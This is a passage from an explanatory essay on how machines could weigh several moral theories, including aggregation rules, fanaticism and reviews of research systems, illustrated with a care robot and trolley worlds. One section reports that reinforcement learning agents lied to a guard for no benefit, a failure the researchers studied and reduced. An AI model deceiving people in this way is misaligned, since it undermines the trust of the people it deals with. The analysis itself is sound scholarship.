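The robot alerts a nurse. Multiplying all the utilitarian scores by ten would no longer change the outcome, because the standard deviation would also be ten times larger.

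The argument for variance starts from a theory that rates all options equally. Such a theory cannot affect a decision, so how far a theory's scores are from being all equal is a reasonable measure of its influence. The standard deviation measures that distance.

Scaling the theories to have equal influence hides whether the choice is trivial or grave on each theory. If the gaps between the options' scores on the rights-based theory shrank to a hundredth of their size, the scaled scores would stay the same. That may be acceptable if there is no fact about how the stakes compare across theories, but if there is one, scaling discards important information.

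Variance scaling can also change the verdict when an option is removed. Suppose the care home bans covert medication and the designers delete C. With only two options left, scaling always gives 1 to the option a theory prefers and −1 to the other, however far apart their original scores were. A now gets 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 and B gets −0.20, so the robot respects the refusal instead of calling the nurse. Without scaling, B would still beat A by 79 to 60. It would be strange for a ban on covert medication to determine whether the robot should call a nurse.

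One remedy is to calculate the variance over all the choices the robot might face, not just its current options. That is hardly practical for a general intelligence, but the designers of a pill-dispensing robot could probably list its choices.

| Rule | A | B | C | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory (utilitarian scores) | 0 | 80 | 100 | Give the medicine covertly |
| My Favourite Option (probability of being right) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | Respect the refusal |
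| Expected choiceworthiness | 60 | 79 | 40 | Alert a nurse |
| Borda scoring | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Respect the refusal |
| Equal variance | 0.01 | 0.44 | −0.46 | Alert a nurse |

Given the same theories and credences, each of these rules gives a definite and repeatable verdict, but the verdicts differ. A designer who picks a rule because it is easy to program may therefore decide, without noticing, whether the robot will drug a resident's food.

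### The moral parliament

Designers could also look for the compromise that supporters of the different theories would reach if they had to bargain. Bostrom (2009) published an early sketch of this idea, which he described as a metaphor that seemed roughly right. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop it into a procedure. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. In a parliament of 100, the care robot would have 40 utilitarian delegates, 35 for the rights-based theory and 25 for care ethics. The procedure has three steps:

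1. The delegates negotiate. They may trade votes, propose new options or agree to support a compromise. They believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.
2. Each delegate votes for one option.
3. The option with the most votes wins. There is no lottery.

If the care robot's delegates fail to agree, A gets 60 votes and C gets 40, so the delegates expect a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C. By their own theory's scores, this gamble is worth 40 to the utilitarians and 60 to each of the other groups. Option B is worth 80 to the utilitarians, 70 to the rights delegates and 90 to the care delegates. Every group does better with B, so they agree on it and the robot alerts a nurse.

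The imaginary lottery gives the majority a reason to negotiate. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, the rights and care delegates could pass A with their 60 votes and ignore the utilitarians. But the deal is still fragile. If everyone else votes for B, the rights delegates can raise the lottery's value to them from 70 to 80.5 by breaking their promise and voting for A. The other groups have a similar incentive, so the procedure needs a rule that makes promises binding.

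The parliament avoids the comparison problem, since delegates consider only their own theory's scores. It also avoids the problem of counting theories, because splitting the utilitarians into two parties with the same aims would still leave 40 votes for the same option. Newberry and Ord hope that it will find compromises that expected choiceworthiness misses. Suppose two theories have equal credence. One option scores 100 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 45 on both. Each extreme option has an expected choiceworthiness of 50, which beats the compromise's 45. But an even lottery between the extremes is also worth 50 to each group of delegates, so the parliament favours the compromise only if its delegates are assumed to dislike risk.

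Newberry and Ord acknowledge a deeper problem, which is that a robot making choices on successive days could go round in a circle. Suppose three theories have equal credence, and one ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If the options come up in pairs, two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Letting the delegates settle all the robot's future choices in one session would prevent this, but nobody could work out what they would agree on. The idea also leaves many details open, such as the voting method and who sets the agenda.

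*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) makes the idea more precise by replacing the imagined debate with bargaining theory. Its main tool is the Nash bargaining solution. For each theory, one calculates how much better a proposed deal is than the outcome if talks failed, and raises that gain to the power of one's credence in the theory. One then multiplies the results together and chooses the deal with the highest product.

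Suppose the robot would choose by the lottery between A and C if bargaining failed. B then offers gains of 40, 10 and 30 on the three theories, and its product is 40^0.40 × 10^0.35 × 30^0.25, or about 23. A is worse than the lottery on the utilitarian theory and C is worse on the other two, so neither is acceptable and B wins. Changing the units of one theory multiplies every product by the same factor, so it cannot change the winner.

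This approach also has drawbacks. If the designers allow deals that involve chance, the best one here is to alert the nurse with a probability of about 93 per cent and otherwise respect the refusal, so the robot would no longer be deterministic. And when there are only two options, the formula cannot account for one theory having much more at stake than another, because it never compares scores between theories and there is no third option to show the size of the gap.

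### Fanaticism

Because expected choiceworthiness takes account of the stakes, a theory on which the stakes are enormous can determine the verdict even if it is very unlikely to be true. Suppose the care robot's designers add an extreme theory of privacy, with a credence of 0.01, and reduce the other credences in proportion. On this theory, telling anyone about a person's health without her permission is monstrous, so B scores −10,000 while A and C score 0. The expected choiceworthiness of B falls from 79 to about −22 (0.99 × 79 − 0.01 × 10,000). A now wins with 59, and C has 40. The robot stops calling the nurse because of a theory that its designers think is 99 per cent likely to be false, and even a credence of 0.002 would have been enough to change the verdict.

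Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory with very low credence dominates a decision because the stakes under that theory are enormous. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right room, and the robot estimates a 50 per cent chance that four people are still in the left room. On a utilitarian theory with a credence of 0.99, the left room is slightly better, with a score of −1 against −2. On a deontological theory with a credence of 0.01, abandoning the person the robot can see is far worse, so the left room scores −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The expected totals are about −101 for the left room and −12 for the right, so the robot enters the right room.

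Szabo and colleagues also define fanaticism formally. A rule is fanatical at a given level of credence if, whatever theories and options a machine starts with, it is possible to add new theories that dictate the final ranking and have a combined credence no higher than that level. They tested four rules against this definition. Maximin chooses the option whose worst score on any theory is highest. The trimmed mean works like expected choiceworthiness, but first discards each option's most extreme scores, up to a chosen share of credence at each end. Highest Median chooses the option with the highest median score, weighted by credence. Here is how the four rules handle the care robot case with the extra theory of privacy, using a trim of 0.1.

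| Rule | A | B | C | Action | When it is fanatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | 59 | −22 | 40 | Respect the refusal | At any credence above zero |
| Maximin | 0 | −10,000 | 0 | A and C tie | At any credence above zero |
| Trimmed mean | 59 | 78 | 40 | Alert a nurse | Only above the trimmed share |
| Highest Median | 100 | 80 | 0 | Respect the refusal | Never |

The trimmed mean works well here only because the credence in the privacy theory is below 0.1. At 0.11, the theory would not be trimmed and B's score would fall to about −1,030, so a small change in a rough estimate could reverse the robot's behaviour. The trim would also discard a reasonable objection based on a theory with a credence of 0.08.

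Highest Median resists fanaticism by going to the opposite extreme. The robot respects the refusal with or without the privacy theory, because more than half of the credence is in theories on which A scores 100. It would do the same even if A scored minus one million on the utilitarian theory, which has a credence of about 0.40. Szabo and colleagues accept that this is a serious drawback and suggest that moderate trimming is probably the best compromise.

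Some of the other rules also resist fanaticism. Under Borda scoring, the privacy theory can do no more than rank B last, and in a parliament of 100 it would have one delegate. Equal variance changes the theory's scores to 0.71 for A and C and −1.41 for B, and B still wins with 0.43. But the scaled scores would be the same if the original score for B had been −10 instead of −10,000. Baker (2024) argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that scaling is an unacceptable remedy because it avoids fanaticism only by ignoring how much is at stake.

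Another remedy is to limit how good or bad an option can be. If the care robot's software allowed no score below −1,000, B would win again, by 68 to 59. Baker objects that some plausible theories have no such limit. On one form of utilitarianism, each extra person's welfare matters as much as everyone else's, however many people there already are. Adding a limit makes it a different theory, so a designer who gives any credence to the unlimited version still has the original problem. Designers can impose a limit anyway, but they should admit they are overruling some of the theories.

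MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism is not a special problem for moral uncertainty, because tiny chances of huge gains or losses cause the same trouble when only the facts are in doubt. Newberry and Ord cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead which suggests that every remedy has a drawback. Any way of dealing with uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances of enormous stakes, be too timid to take good risks, or make inconsistent choices between pairs of options.

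The strength of the fanaticism objection also depends on what the credences measure. Szabo and colleagues treat a theory's credence as the extent to which a society supports it, and it is undemocratic for a view with 1 per cent support to determine what a robot does. If a credence measures the evidence for a theory, the objection is weaker. A nurse who thought there was a 1 per cent chance that a pill was poisonous would be right not to hand it out. When credences measure evidence, designers should closely examine the reasons for the number −10,000, since the decision depends on it.

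### Absolute prohibitions and theories without numbers

It is unclear how to score an act that a theory forbids absolutely. Minus infinity, the score that seems natural, would rule the act out if the robot had any credence above zero in that theory. If each option were forbidden by some theory, every option would have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity and the robot could not rank them. If an option scored plus infinity on one theory and minus infinity on another, its expected choiceworthiness would be undefined.

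The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two alternatives. One gives each option two scores. The first records whether the option breaks a prohibition, and the second covers everything else and matters only when options tie on the first. But the agent must then minimise the risk of breaking a prohibition, whatever else it has to sacrifice. If revealing a resident's medical details were prohibited, a care robot could hardly remind her aloud to take a pill, because a visitor might overhear.

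The other alternative uses ordinary numbers but limits how much good consequences can count. For example, saving any number of lives might be worth at most 100, while killing an innocent person scores −1,000. Saving lives could then never justify an action that was certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough lives could justify up to a 10 per cent risk of killing one (0.1 × 1,000 = 100). This fits how most people think about risk better than the paired scores do.

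With numbers like these, an absolute prohibition need not determine the whole decision. Suppose covert medication scores −1,000 on the rights-based theory. The expected choiceworthiness of C falls from 40 to −310, but the robot still alerts a nurse. If alerting a nurse scored −1,000 instead, B would fall to about −296 and the robot would respect the refusal. This is not fanaticism, because the designers' credence in the theory is as high as 0.35. If they are certain of a prohibition, or the law imposes one, they can delete the forbidden option before the robot calculates, provided that deleting it does not change their rule's verdict on the remaining options.

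Some theories only rank the options, while others also give them meaningful numbers. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that designers can combine the two kinds by using Borda scores for the theories that only rank options and then scaling all the theories to equal variance. Suppose the rights-based theory only ranks A above B and B above C. Its Borda scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22 after scaling. Combined with the scaled scores for the other two theories, they give totals of 0.08 for A, 0.33 for B and −0.41 for C, so the robot alerts a nurse. The method treats the gap between A and B as equal to the gap between B and C, which the rights-based theory does not support, but any method that includes a bare ranking in a weighted sum has to assume something about the gaps.

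## Systems that weigh several moral views

The credences used in the care robot calculations, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, were invented. Some researchers who build such systems have estimated the credences from a survey, some have set them by hand or replaced them with a ranking, and others have relied on a language model's judgments. They have tested their systems on survey data, written scenarios and small simulated worlds, but not on real robots.

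### Weights from a survey

In *Computer Says I Don't Know*, Andreia Martinho, Maarten Kroesen and Caspar Chorus took their weights from a 2017 survey of 99 regular car commuters in the Netherlands. Each commuter supported or opposed 16 transport policies. Every policy would raise or lower car tax by 300 euros a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and road deaths by five a year.

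The researchers then fitted a latent class model, which sorts people into groups according to the trade-offs their answers imply and estimates each group's size and preferences at the same time. They settled on three groups. The first, 14 per cent of people, cared mainly about lower tax. The second, 65 per cent, wanted improvements in all four respects, above all fewer serious injuries. The third, 22 per cent, cared most about travel time. The system uses each group's share as a credence and chooses the policy with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

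For example, one of the 16 policies raises tax and lengthens journeys but reduces injuries and deaths, while another does the opposite.

| Group | Share | Safer, slower, dearer | Faster, cheaper, more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly tax | 0.14 | −2.43 | 1.39 |
| All four | 0.65 | 3.56 | −0.52 |
| Mainly time | 0.22 | −0.40 | 2.88 |
| Weighted total | | 1.88 | 0.48 |

Two of the three groups prefer the dangerous policy, but the safer one wins because the largest group strongly prefers it.

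Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus compared this system with one that fitted a single set of preferences to everybody. The two systems ranked the original 16 policies identically. They chose differently in 85 (1.7 per cent) of 5,000 random pairs of policies that the researchers then generated with less extreme effects. In one of these 85 pairs, the single-view system chose a policy that saved time but led to more deaths, while the three-group system chose a slower and safer one. The systems disagreed on close calls, where each scored the two policies within about 0.15 of each other. Representing moral disagreement made little difference here, though many such cases would still arise over thousands of decisions.

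Even with the survey, the designers relied partly on their own judgment. A standard statistical criterion favoured four or more groups, but the researchers stopped at three because more would have been hard to interpret. The scores also have a hidden bias against groups that answer inconsistently. This kind of model measures preferences relative to the randomness in people's answers, so these groups get scores closer to zero and have less influence than their size suggests. This is a statistical version of the problem of comparing scores between theories.

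Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus argue that designers should generally prefer the three-group system because it explains the commuters' choices better. That is a good reason to think the system describes the commuters more accurately, but not to think its own choices are morally better.

### Learning agents in trolley worlds

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) let the designer set the credence in each moral theory by hand. They trained their agents under many different credences, so a designer can change the credences later without retraining the agent.

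Their agents move around a small grid on which a trolley is rolling towards several people. If the agent reaches a switch in time, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits one bystander. The utilitarian score is minus the number of people harmed. The deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes, so it is −1 for diverting the trolley and 0 for doing nothing.

Ecoffet and Lehman compared two ways to combine the theories. In Nash voting, each theory has its own learning program with a fixed budget of votes. At every step, the programs vote for or against the possible moves, and the agent makes the move with the highest credence-weighted total. Each program learns to use its votes to get the best score for its own theory. Variance voting is a version of the equal-variance rule in which the agent averages the spread of each theory's scores over all the situations it meets, not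 just over its current options.

The stakes did not affect the result of Nash voting when a run contained only one decision. Saving votes had no benefit, so each program cast all of its votes for its preferred option, and the theory with more credence always won. An agent with a credence of 0.49 in utilitarianism would let the trolley hit ten people rather than divert it into one. When a run contained two trolley problems and the programs did not know how many people the second would involve, they learned to save some votes if the first had low stakes.

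Variance voting took account of the stakes in both cases. In a simplified version with one choice and between one and ten people on the track, the agent diverts the trolley away from ten people if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 0.37, but away from two people only if that credence is above about 0.84. Averaging the spread over many runs preserves the difference between two victims and ten, whereas scaling within a single choice does not.

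A second world adds a way to compromise. The agent can push a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley but harms him, or divert the trolley into two people.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley into two people | −2 | −1 |
| Let it hit ten people | −10 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly the best option on the utilitarian view and a minor wrong on the deontological one. With equal credences, the equal-variance rule gives it a score of 0.49, compared with −0.27 for pushing and −0.21 for doing nothing. Agents using variance voting chose it when the credences were similar. Agents using Nash voting almost never did, because the stronger program could always secure its top-ranked option. Nash voting occasionally produced a compromise when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the programs without giving them information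 about which theory they were voting against.

Like the equal-variance rule, variance voting can change its verdict when the list of options changes. In another world, the agent can also trigger a "doomsday" event that scores −300 on the utilitarian view and −10 on the deontological one. Neither theory would recommend it, but adding it spreads out the utilitarian scores so much that the gap between one victim and ten becomes relatively tiny. In the simplified version, the credence in utilitarianism needed to save the ten rises from 0.37 to about 0.78. An agent with equal credences would therefore let ten people be hit because a much worse option was available. Designers could delete an option that every theory rejects, but they would have to restore it if they gave even a tiny credence to a new theory that favoured it. Nash voting did not have this problem.

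### The agent that lies for nothing

The most instructive failure involved planning ahead. In this world, a guard protects the large man, so the agent must lie to the guard before it can push him. The lie doesn't affect the utilitarian score. On the deontological view, lying is wrong but pushing is much worse. The agent could reasonably tell the truth and do nothing, or lie and then push. But agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method, often lied and then didn't push, which is pointless on both views.

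Suppose there are five people on the track, so pushing the man scores 4 on the utilitarian view. On the deontological view, pushing scores −4 and lying scores −0.5. Assume that scores are comparable across the two views, and that the credences are 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.6 in deontology.

1. At the guard, the utilitarian estimate assumes that the agent will go on to push the man, so lying gets 1.6 points (0.4 × 4). The deontological estimate assumes that the agent will not push him, so it counts only the lie, which is 0.3 points against (0.6 × 0.5). The agent lies.
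2. At the large man, pushing has 1.6 points in its favour and 2.4 against (0.6 × 4). The agent leaves him alone.

Ecoffet and Lehman call this the illusion of control. Q-learning calculates each theory's estimates as if that theory would determine every later move. Their method, Variance-SARSA, bases the estimates on the move the agent will make after combining the theories. Since the push will not follow, there is no longer a utilitarian case for lying, and the agent should tell the truth. The pointless lie became rare with this method, and they attribute the remaining cases to unstable training.

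A care robot could make the same mistake if it woke a resident at night to give her medicine, expecting to override her if she refused, and then respected her refusal. Every rule in the previous section is for choosing between complete courses of action, so designers who apply one of them separately at each step may get behaviour that none of the theories supports.

These experiments are better evidence about how the methods can fail than about how well they would work in practice. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version once. Where training was unstable, they showed the results they judged most representative. They also constructed a case in which training with variance voting never settles, because adopting either move changes the spread of the scores so that the other move wins.

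### Arguments from hindsight

Some systems avoid numerical credences, which are hard to justify. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes one based on a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The agent considers how each choice could turn out and whether the choice would be defensible afterwards. Suppose someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses the coin and loses, she can still defend the toss as a good gamble. If she takes the apple, she has no good defence for giving up an even chance of something far better, so she should toss the coin.

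In the program, an objection to an outcome succeeds only if some moral theory rates that outcome worse than an outcome of another choice and also rated the other choice better beforehand, given the probabilities. A choice's acceptability is the total probability of the outcomes that no objection succeeds against, and the program picks the choice with the highest acceptability.

Kolker and colleagues tried this on an automated university library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system has data showing that all the other students borrowed the same book. If it recommends the book, there is a 60 per cent chance that the student will use it. The student's chance of passing is 70 per cent with the book and 30 per cent without it, so it is 54 per cent if the system recommends the book (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). There is also a 5 per cent chance that the other students will find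 out that the system used their data.

If only passing matters, the system recommends the book. If discovery is five times as bad as passing is good, recommending the book is worth 0.29 (0.54 − 5 × 0.05) and saying nothing is worth 0.30, so the system says nothing.

The researchers then combined the first of these views with a rule against misusing personal data. Recommending the book always breaks the rule, so every outcome of that choice is open to a successful objection and the choice has an acceptability of 0. If the system says nothing, there is a 70 per cent chance that the student will fail, which is open to objection on the consequentialist view. There is no objection if the student passes anyway, so saying nothing has an acceptability of 0.3, and the system chooses it.

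The procedure strongly favours the rule, even though the two views seem to have equal standing here. Even if the book raised the student's chance of passing from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, saying nothing would still win, by 0.01 to 0. The procedure counts how often each view gives grounds for objection but not how serious the objection is, so a rule that one choice is certain to break will almost always outweigh a benefit that is only likely.

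### Planning with ranked theories

The library system makes a single choice, but the same researchers extended the method to sequences of actions in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. The people responsible for the machine rank the moral theories and can place several at the same level. If a plan is preferable under a higher-ranked theory, lower-ranked theories cannot be grounds for objecting to it. The program chooses the plan with the lowest "non-acceptability", which is the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes that meet objections. An outcome that meets several objections is counted more than once.

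Their test case is an old puzzle in ethics. Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to take it. A new supply will arrive in 200 minutes. In every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying and Carla would have a 10 per cent chance. Hal can wait, or he can go to Carla's house, with a 20 per cent chance of being caught on the way.

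| Ranking of the moral views | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare equal | Take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Take the insulin | 0 |
| Both equal, alongside an absolute ban on stealing | Take the insulin | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without payment first, Carla's welfare second | Take the insulin and leave as much money as possible | 0.147 |

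These results mostly match common intuitions. Hal is in more danger than Carla, so he takes the insulin unless her welfare has absolute priority. Adding the ban on stealing raises non-acceptability by 0.128. That matches the chance that Hal survives two ten-minute periods and avoids being caught (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4), which suggests that the ban produces objections only when he lives long enough to steal. The improvement in the last row over the one above it may not be due to the payment, because the researchers also moved Carla's welfare down the ranking in that run.

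A ranking is easier to agree on than a set of credences, but it can express only two attitudes to a pair of theories, a tie or absolute priority. If Carla's welfare comes first, Hal must accept almost certain death to spare her the slightest risk. A designer who is 70 per cent sure of one theory and 30 per cent sure of another cannot express this in a ranking. The method also becomes slow as problems grow, because the number of possible histories can increase exponentially. Kolker and colleagues recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

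### Five moral perspectives from a language model

All these designers had to write the theories' scores themselves. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2026), in *AMULED*, had a language model supply them. Their method has four stages:

1. An agent learns its main task by reinforcement learning, with no moral guidance.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, judges the agent's possible moves from five perspectives: consequentialist, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. It gives each move a score for each perspective.
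3. A program combines the five sets of scores. It gives less weight to a perspective that disagrees with the others, then merges them using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence from several sources.
4. The combined scores become rewards in a second round of training. A penalty discourages the agent from straying too far from what it learned in the first.

The third stage uses a method from engineering for merging readings from several sensors. In the simplest case, it multiplies the support that each source gives to an option and rescales the results to add up to 1. This can turn several mild preferences into a strong one. If five perspectives each give one move 0.6 and another 0.4, the combined support for the first is about 0.88 (0.6⁵ divided by the sum of 0.6⁵ and 0.4⁵).

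Discounting the outlier makes sense for five independent sensors, since a thermometer that disagrees with four others is probably broken. Here, though, all the scores come from one language model and may share its mistakes. Discounting an outlier is also more questionable in ethics, because the only moral perspective that counts against hidden medicine may reflect an important concern that the others miss.

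### What the AMULED results measure

Dubey and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds. In Finding Milk, a robot crosses a grid of 64 squares to fetch milk. On the way it can soothe five crying babies by passing through their squares, but it wakes any of the six sleeping babies whose squares it enters. In Driving and Rescuing, a car on a five-lane road must avoid other cars, change lanes as little as possible and pick up trapped grandmothers by driving through their positions. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

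| Agent | Steps to milk | Babies soothed | Babies woken | Collisions | Lane changes | Rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task only | 14.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 16.2 | 5.9 |
| "Human" feedback | 14.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 52.9 | 9.8 |
| Handwritten moral reward | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 167.1 | 19.1 |
| Care perspective alone | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 60.0 | 12.0 |
| Majority vote of five | 14.0 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 42.5 | 13.5 |
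| AMULED | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 54.2 | 13.6 |

AMULED soothed 63.1 per cent more crying babies than the agent trained on "human" feedback, woke 60.3 per cent fewer sleeping ones and rescued 38.4 per cent more grandmothers. According to the abstract, its paths to the milk were 5.1 per cent longer, but in the results they were about 5 per cent shorter (14.2 steps against 14.9). AMULED's paths were slightly longer than those of the agent trained only on the main task.

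The researchers generated the "human" feedback with programs that followed rules about babies and grandmothers. AMULED therefore outperformed one source of simulated feedback, and the comparison does not show how it would do against real human judgment.

Finding Milk is also a poor test of moral uncertainty, because none of the five perspectives gives any obvious reason to wake babies or ignore their cries. The experiment shows that a language model can train an agent in some uncontroversial behaviour. A short handwritten reward worked better, and the care perspective alone did about as well as all five together.

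Driving and Rescuing is more informative because its goals conflict. The handwritten reward produced the most rescues but also 12.5 collisions per run. AMULED had fewer collisions than an agent trained on any single perspective, which is some evidence that combining them helped. But the elaborate method of combining them may not have mattered, because a simple majority vote did about as well on collisions and rescues with fewer lane changes.

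Compared with the agent that only tried to avoid crashes, AMULED rescued about eight more grandmothers per run and had one more collision. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a collision is. Moral theories might disagree about this, and the experiment does not resolve it.

The labels on the perspectives may also be misleading. The agent trained on the consequentialist perspective had more collisions (8.7) and fewer rescues (6.9) than AMULED, though a consequentialist agent should have done better. Its behavior probably reflects how GPT-4o-mini responds to a prompt about consequentialism more than it reflects the theory. GPT-4o-mini also made spatial errors. Some of its responses stated that a baby was asleep to the right and that waking the baby was wrong, but still recommended going right. A larger model, GPT-4o, handled a similar prompt better, so stronger models may avoid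 this error. Dubey and colleagues recommend the method only for routine, low-stakes tasks.

### Weights that change with the situation

The systems described so far give a theory the same initial weight for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a theory deserves less weight where the machine cannot apply it reliably. People usually state their moral preferences about scenarios with known outcomes, but a robot in a real emergency may have to guess the outcomes.

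Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues. An unconscious patient in the right room will die without help. The robot has time for only one room. It has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological rule to help anyone in immediate danger.

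The utilitarian case for the insulin depends on a forecast about the blockade, which a small robot with little time will make badly. Szabo and Modgil therefore give utilitarianism a reliability of 0.1 for the left room. Its reliability for the right room is 1, as is that of the deontological rule for both rooms. The robot multiplies each credence by the reliability and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the left room, 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which become about 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for the rule. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. (A more cautious version takes the smaller of the credence and the reliability instead of multiplying them, and gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the left room.)

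The same approach can weaken the case for following a rule. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park makes sense until somebody there needs an ambulance. Szabo and Modgil suggest that a machine should trust its rules less in situations that the rules' writers did not foresee.

### Why both theories can lose

Using different weights for different options can violate the weak Pareto principle, which holds that if every theory ranks one option above another, the combined verdict should too. This is a very modest requirement, but Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of context-adjusted rules violates it, including expected choiceworthiness with either of their adjustments.

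They show this with two forms of utilitarianism. Act utilitarianism evaluates each act by its consequences, and gives the left room a score of 1 and the right room 0. Two-level utilitarianism relies on established rules where they apply and on calculated consequences where they don't, and gives the left room 4 and the right room 3. The left room scores one point higher under both theories.

The robot in this version has very little computing power, so every calculation of consequences gets a reliability of 0.1. Only the two-level theory's score for the right room does not depend on such a calculation. It comes from a simple rule to save lives and has a reliability of 1.

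| | Left room: weight | Left room: score | Right room: weight | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the right room, although both theories prefer the left. With the original credences for both rooms, the right room would have scored only 1.2. It wins because the adjustment makes its score depend mostly on the theory with the higher scores, while the left room's score still depends mostly on the theory with the lower scores.

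Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in most or all groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, largely because they more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is not necessarily a fault and that the usual tests for combining theories may need rethinking in such settings.

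But the comparison does not remove the problem, because admission rates have a natural zero and moral scores usually do not. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores does not change its recommendation, since the left room still scores one point higher. The left room then gets 1 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1), the right room gets 0, and the robot goes left. Adding or subtracting a constant never affects the choice when every option has the same weights, but here it determines which room the robot enters. Designers using this method would have to explain what a score of zero means for each theory.

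A simpler way to deal with an unreliable forecast is for the robot to keep its moral credences and reduce the expected benefit of saving the insulin, since whether the blockade will last is a question of fact. If the robot thought there was only a 30 per cent chance that the hospital would need the insulin, the utilitarian score could reflect that. This would keep empirical and moral uncertainty separate and would never overrule a preference that all the theories shared. It would help less if the robot could not estimate the probability, which is the situation that worries Szabo and Modgil most. They have not tested their adjustments experimentally, and they do not claim that people reason this way or that machines should.

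### Weights that change over time

People's moral weights may also change for reasons unrelated to the machine. Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in later sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. For some, the priorities implied by their answers also shifted, and models trained on earlier answers became worse at predicting later ones.

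This matters for any system that takes its weights from a survey. The two systems built from the Dutch commuters' answers disagreed in 1.7 per cent of cases. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but if the commuters changed their answers as often as the people in the kidney study, repeating the survey might affect the system's choices more than dividing the commuters into groups did.

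Designers cannot just update the weights whenever people's answers change. If someone changes her mind after learning what dialysis is like, her view is better informed and a machine should probably follow it, but an answer that changed because she was tired is no reason to change the machine. The answers alone may look the same in both cases, so designers would have to ask people why their answers changed.

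### Weights given in words

The developers of general-purpose language models mostly describe moral priorities in prose. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility it would bring to open factual ones, and to spread its confidence over different ethical views in proportion to the evidence rather than adopt a single fixed theory. This is close to Bogosian's proposal, except that the constitution contains no list of theories, no credences and no formula for combining them. It also tells Claude to strongly prefer conventional behaviour, and to treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning may have gone wrong.

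The constitution combines this open-endedness with a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is not supposed to weigh these against anything else, however persuasive the argument for crossing one may seem. Each prohibition restricts only what Claude does and does not require it to stop others from doing the same, so Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing. The prohibitions therefore cannot conflict with each other as "respect refusals" and "report missed doses" do. This is a stronger guarantee than Marcus's test of consistency, which requires only that people could obey all the rules in some possible world. However, refusing may break some other moral requirement that is not on the list.

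OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is less concerned with choosing between ethical theories. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest evidence of it, but they must stay within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and remain subject to human oversight. OpenAI says it relies on values because more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Under this approach, more of a model's doubt will be about what people want than about which moral theory is true.

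Priorities written in prose can cover situations that nobody foresaw, which a table of scores cannot do, but they are much harder to check. An inspector could raise the care robot's credence in utilitarianism from 0.40 to 0.45 and calculate which of its decisions would change. Nobody can calculate the effect of telling a language model to give human agency slightly more weight, so the developers have to train the model and see what it does.

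## Declining to answer, asking a person or tossing a coin

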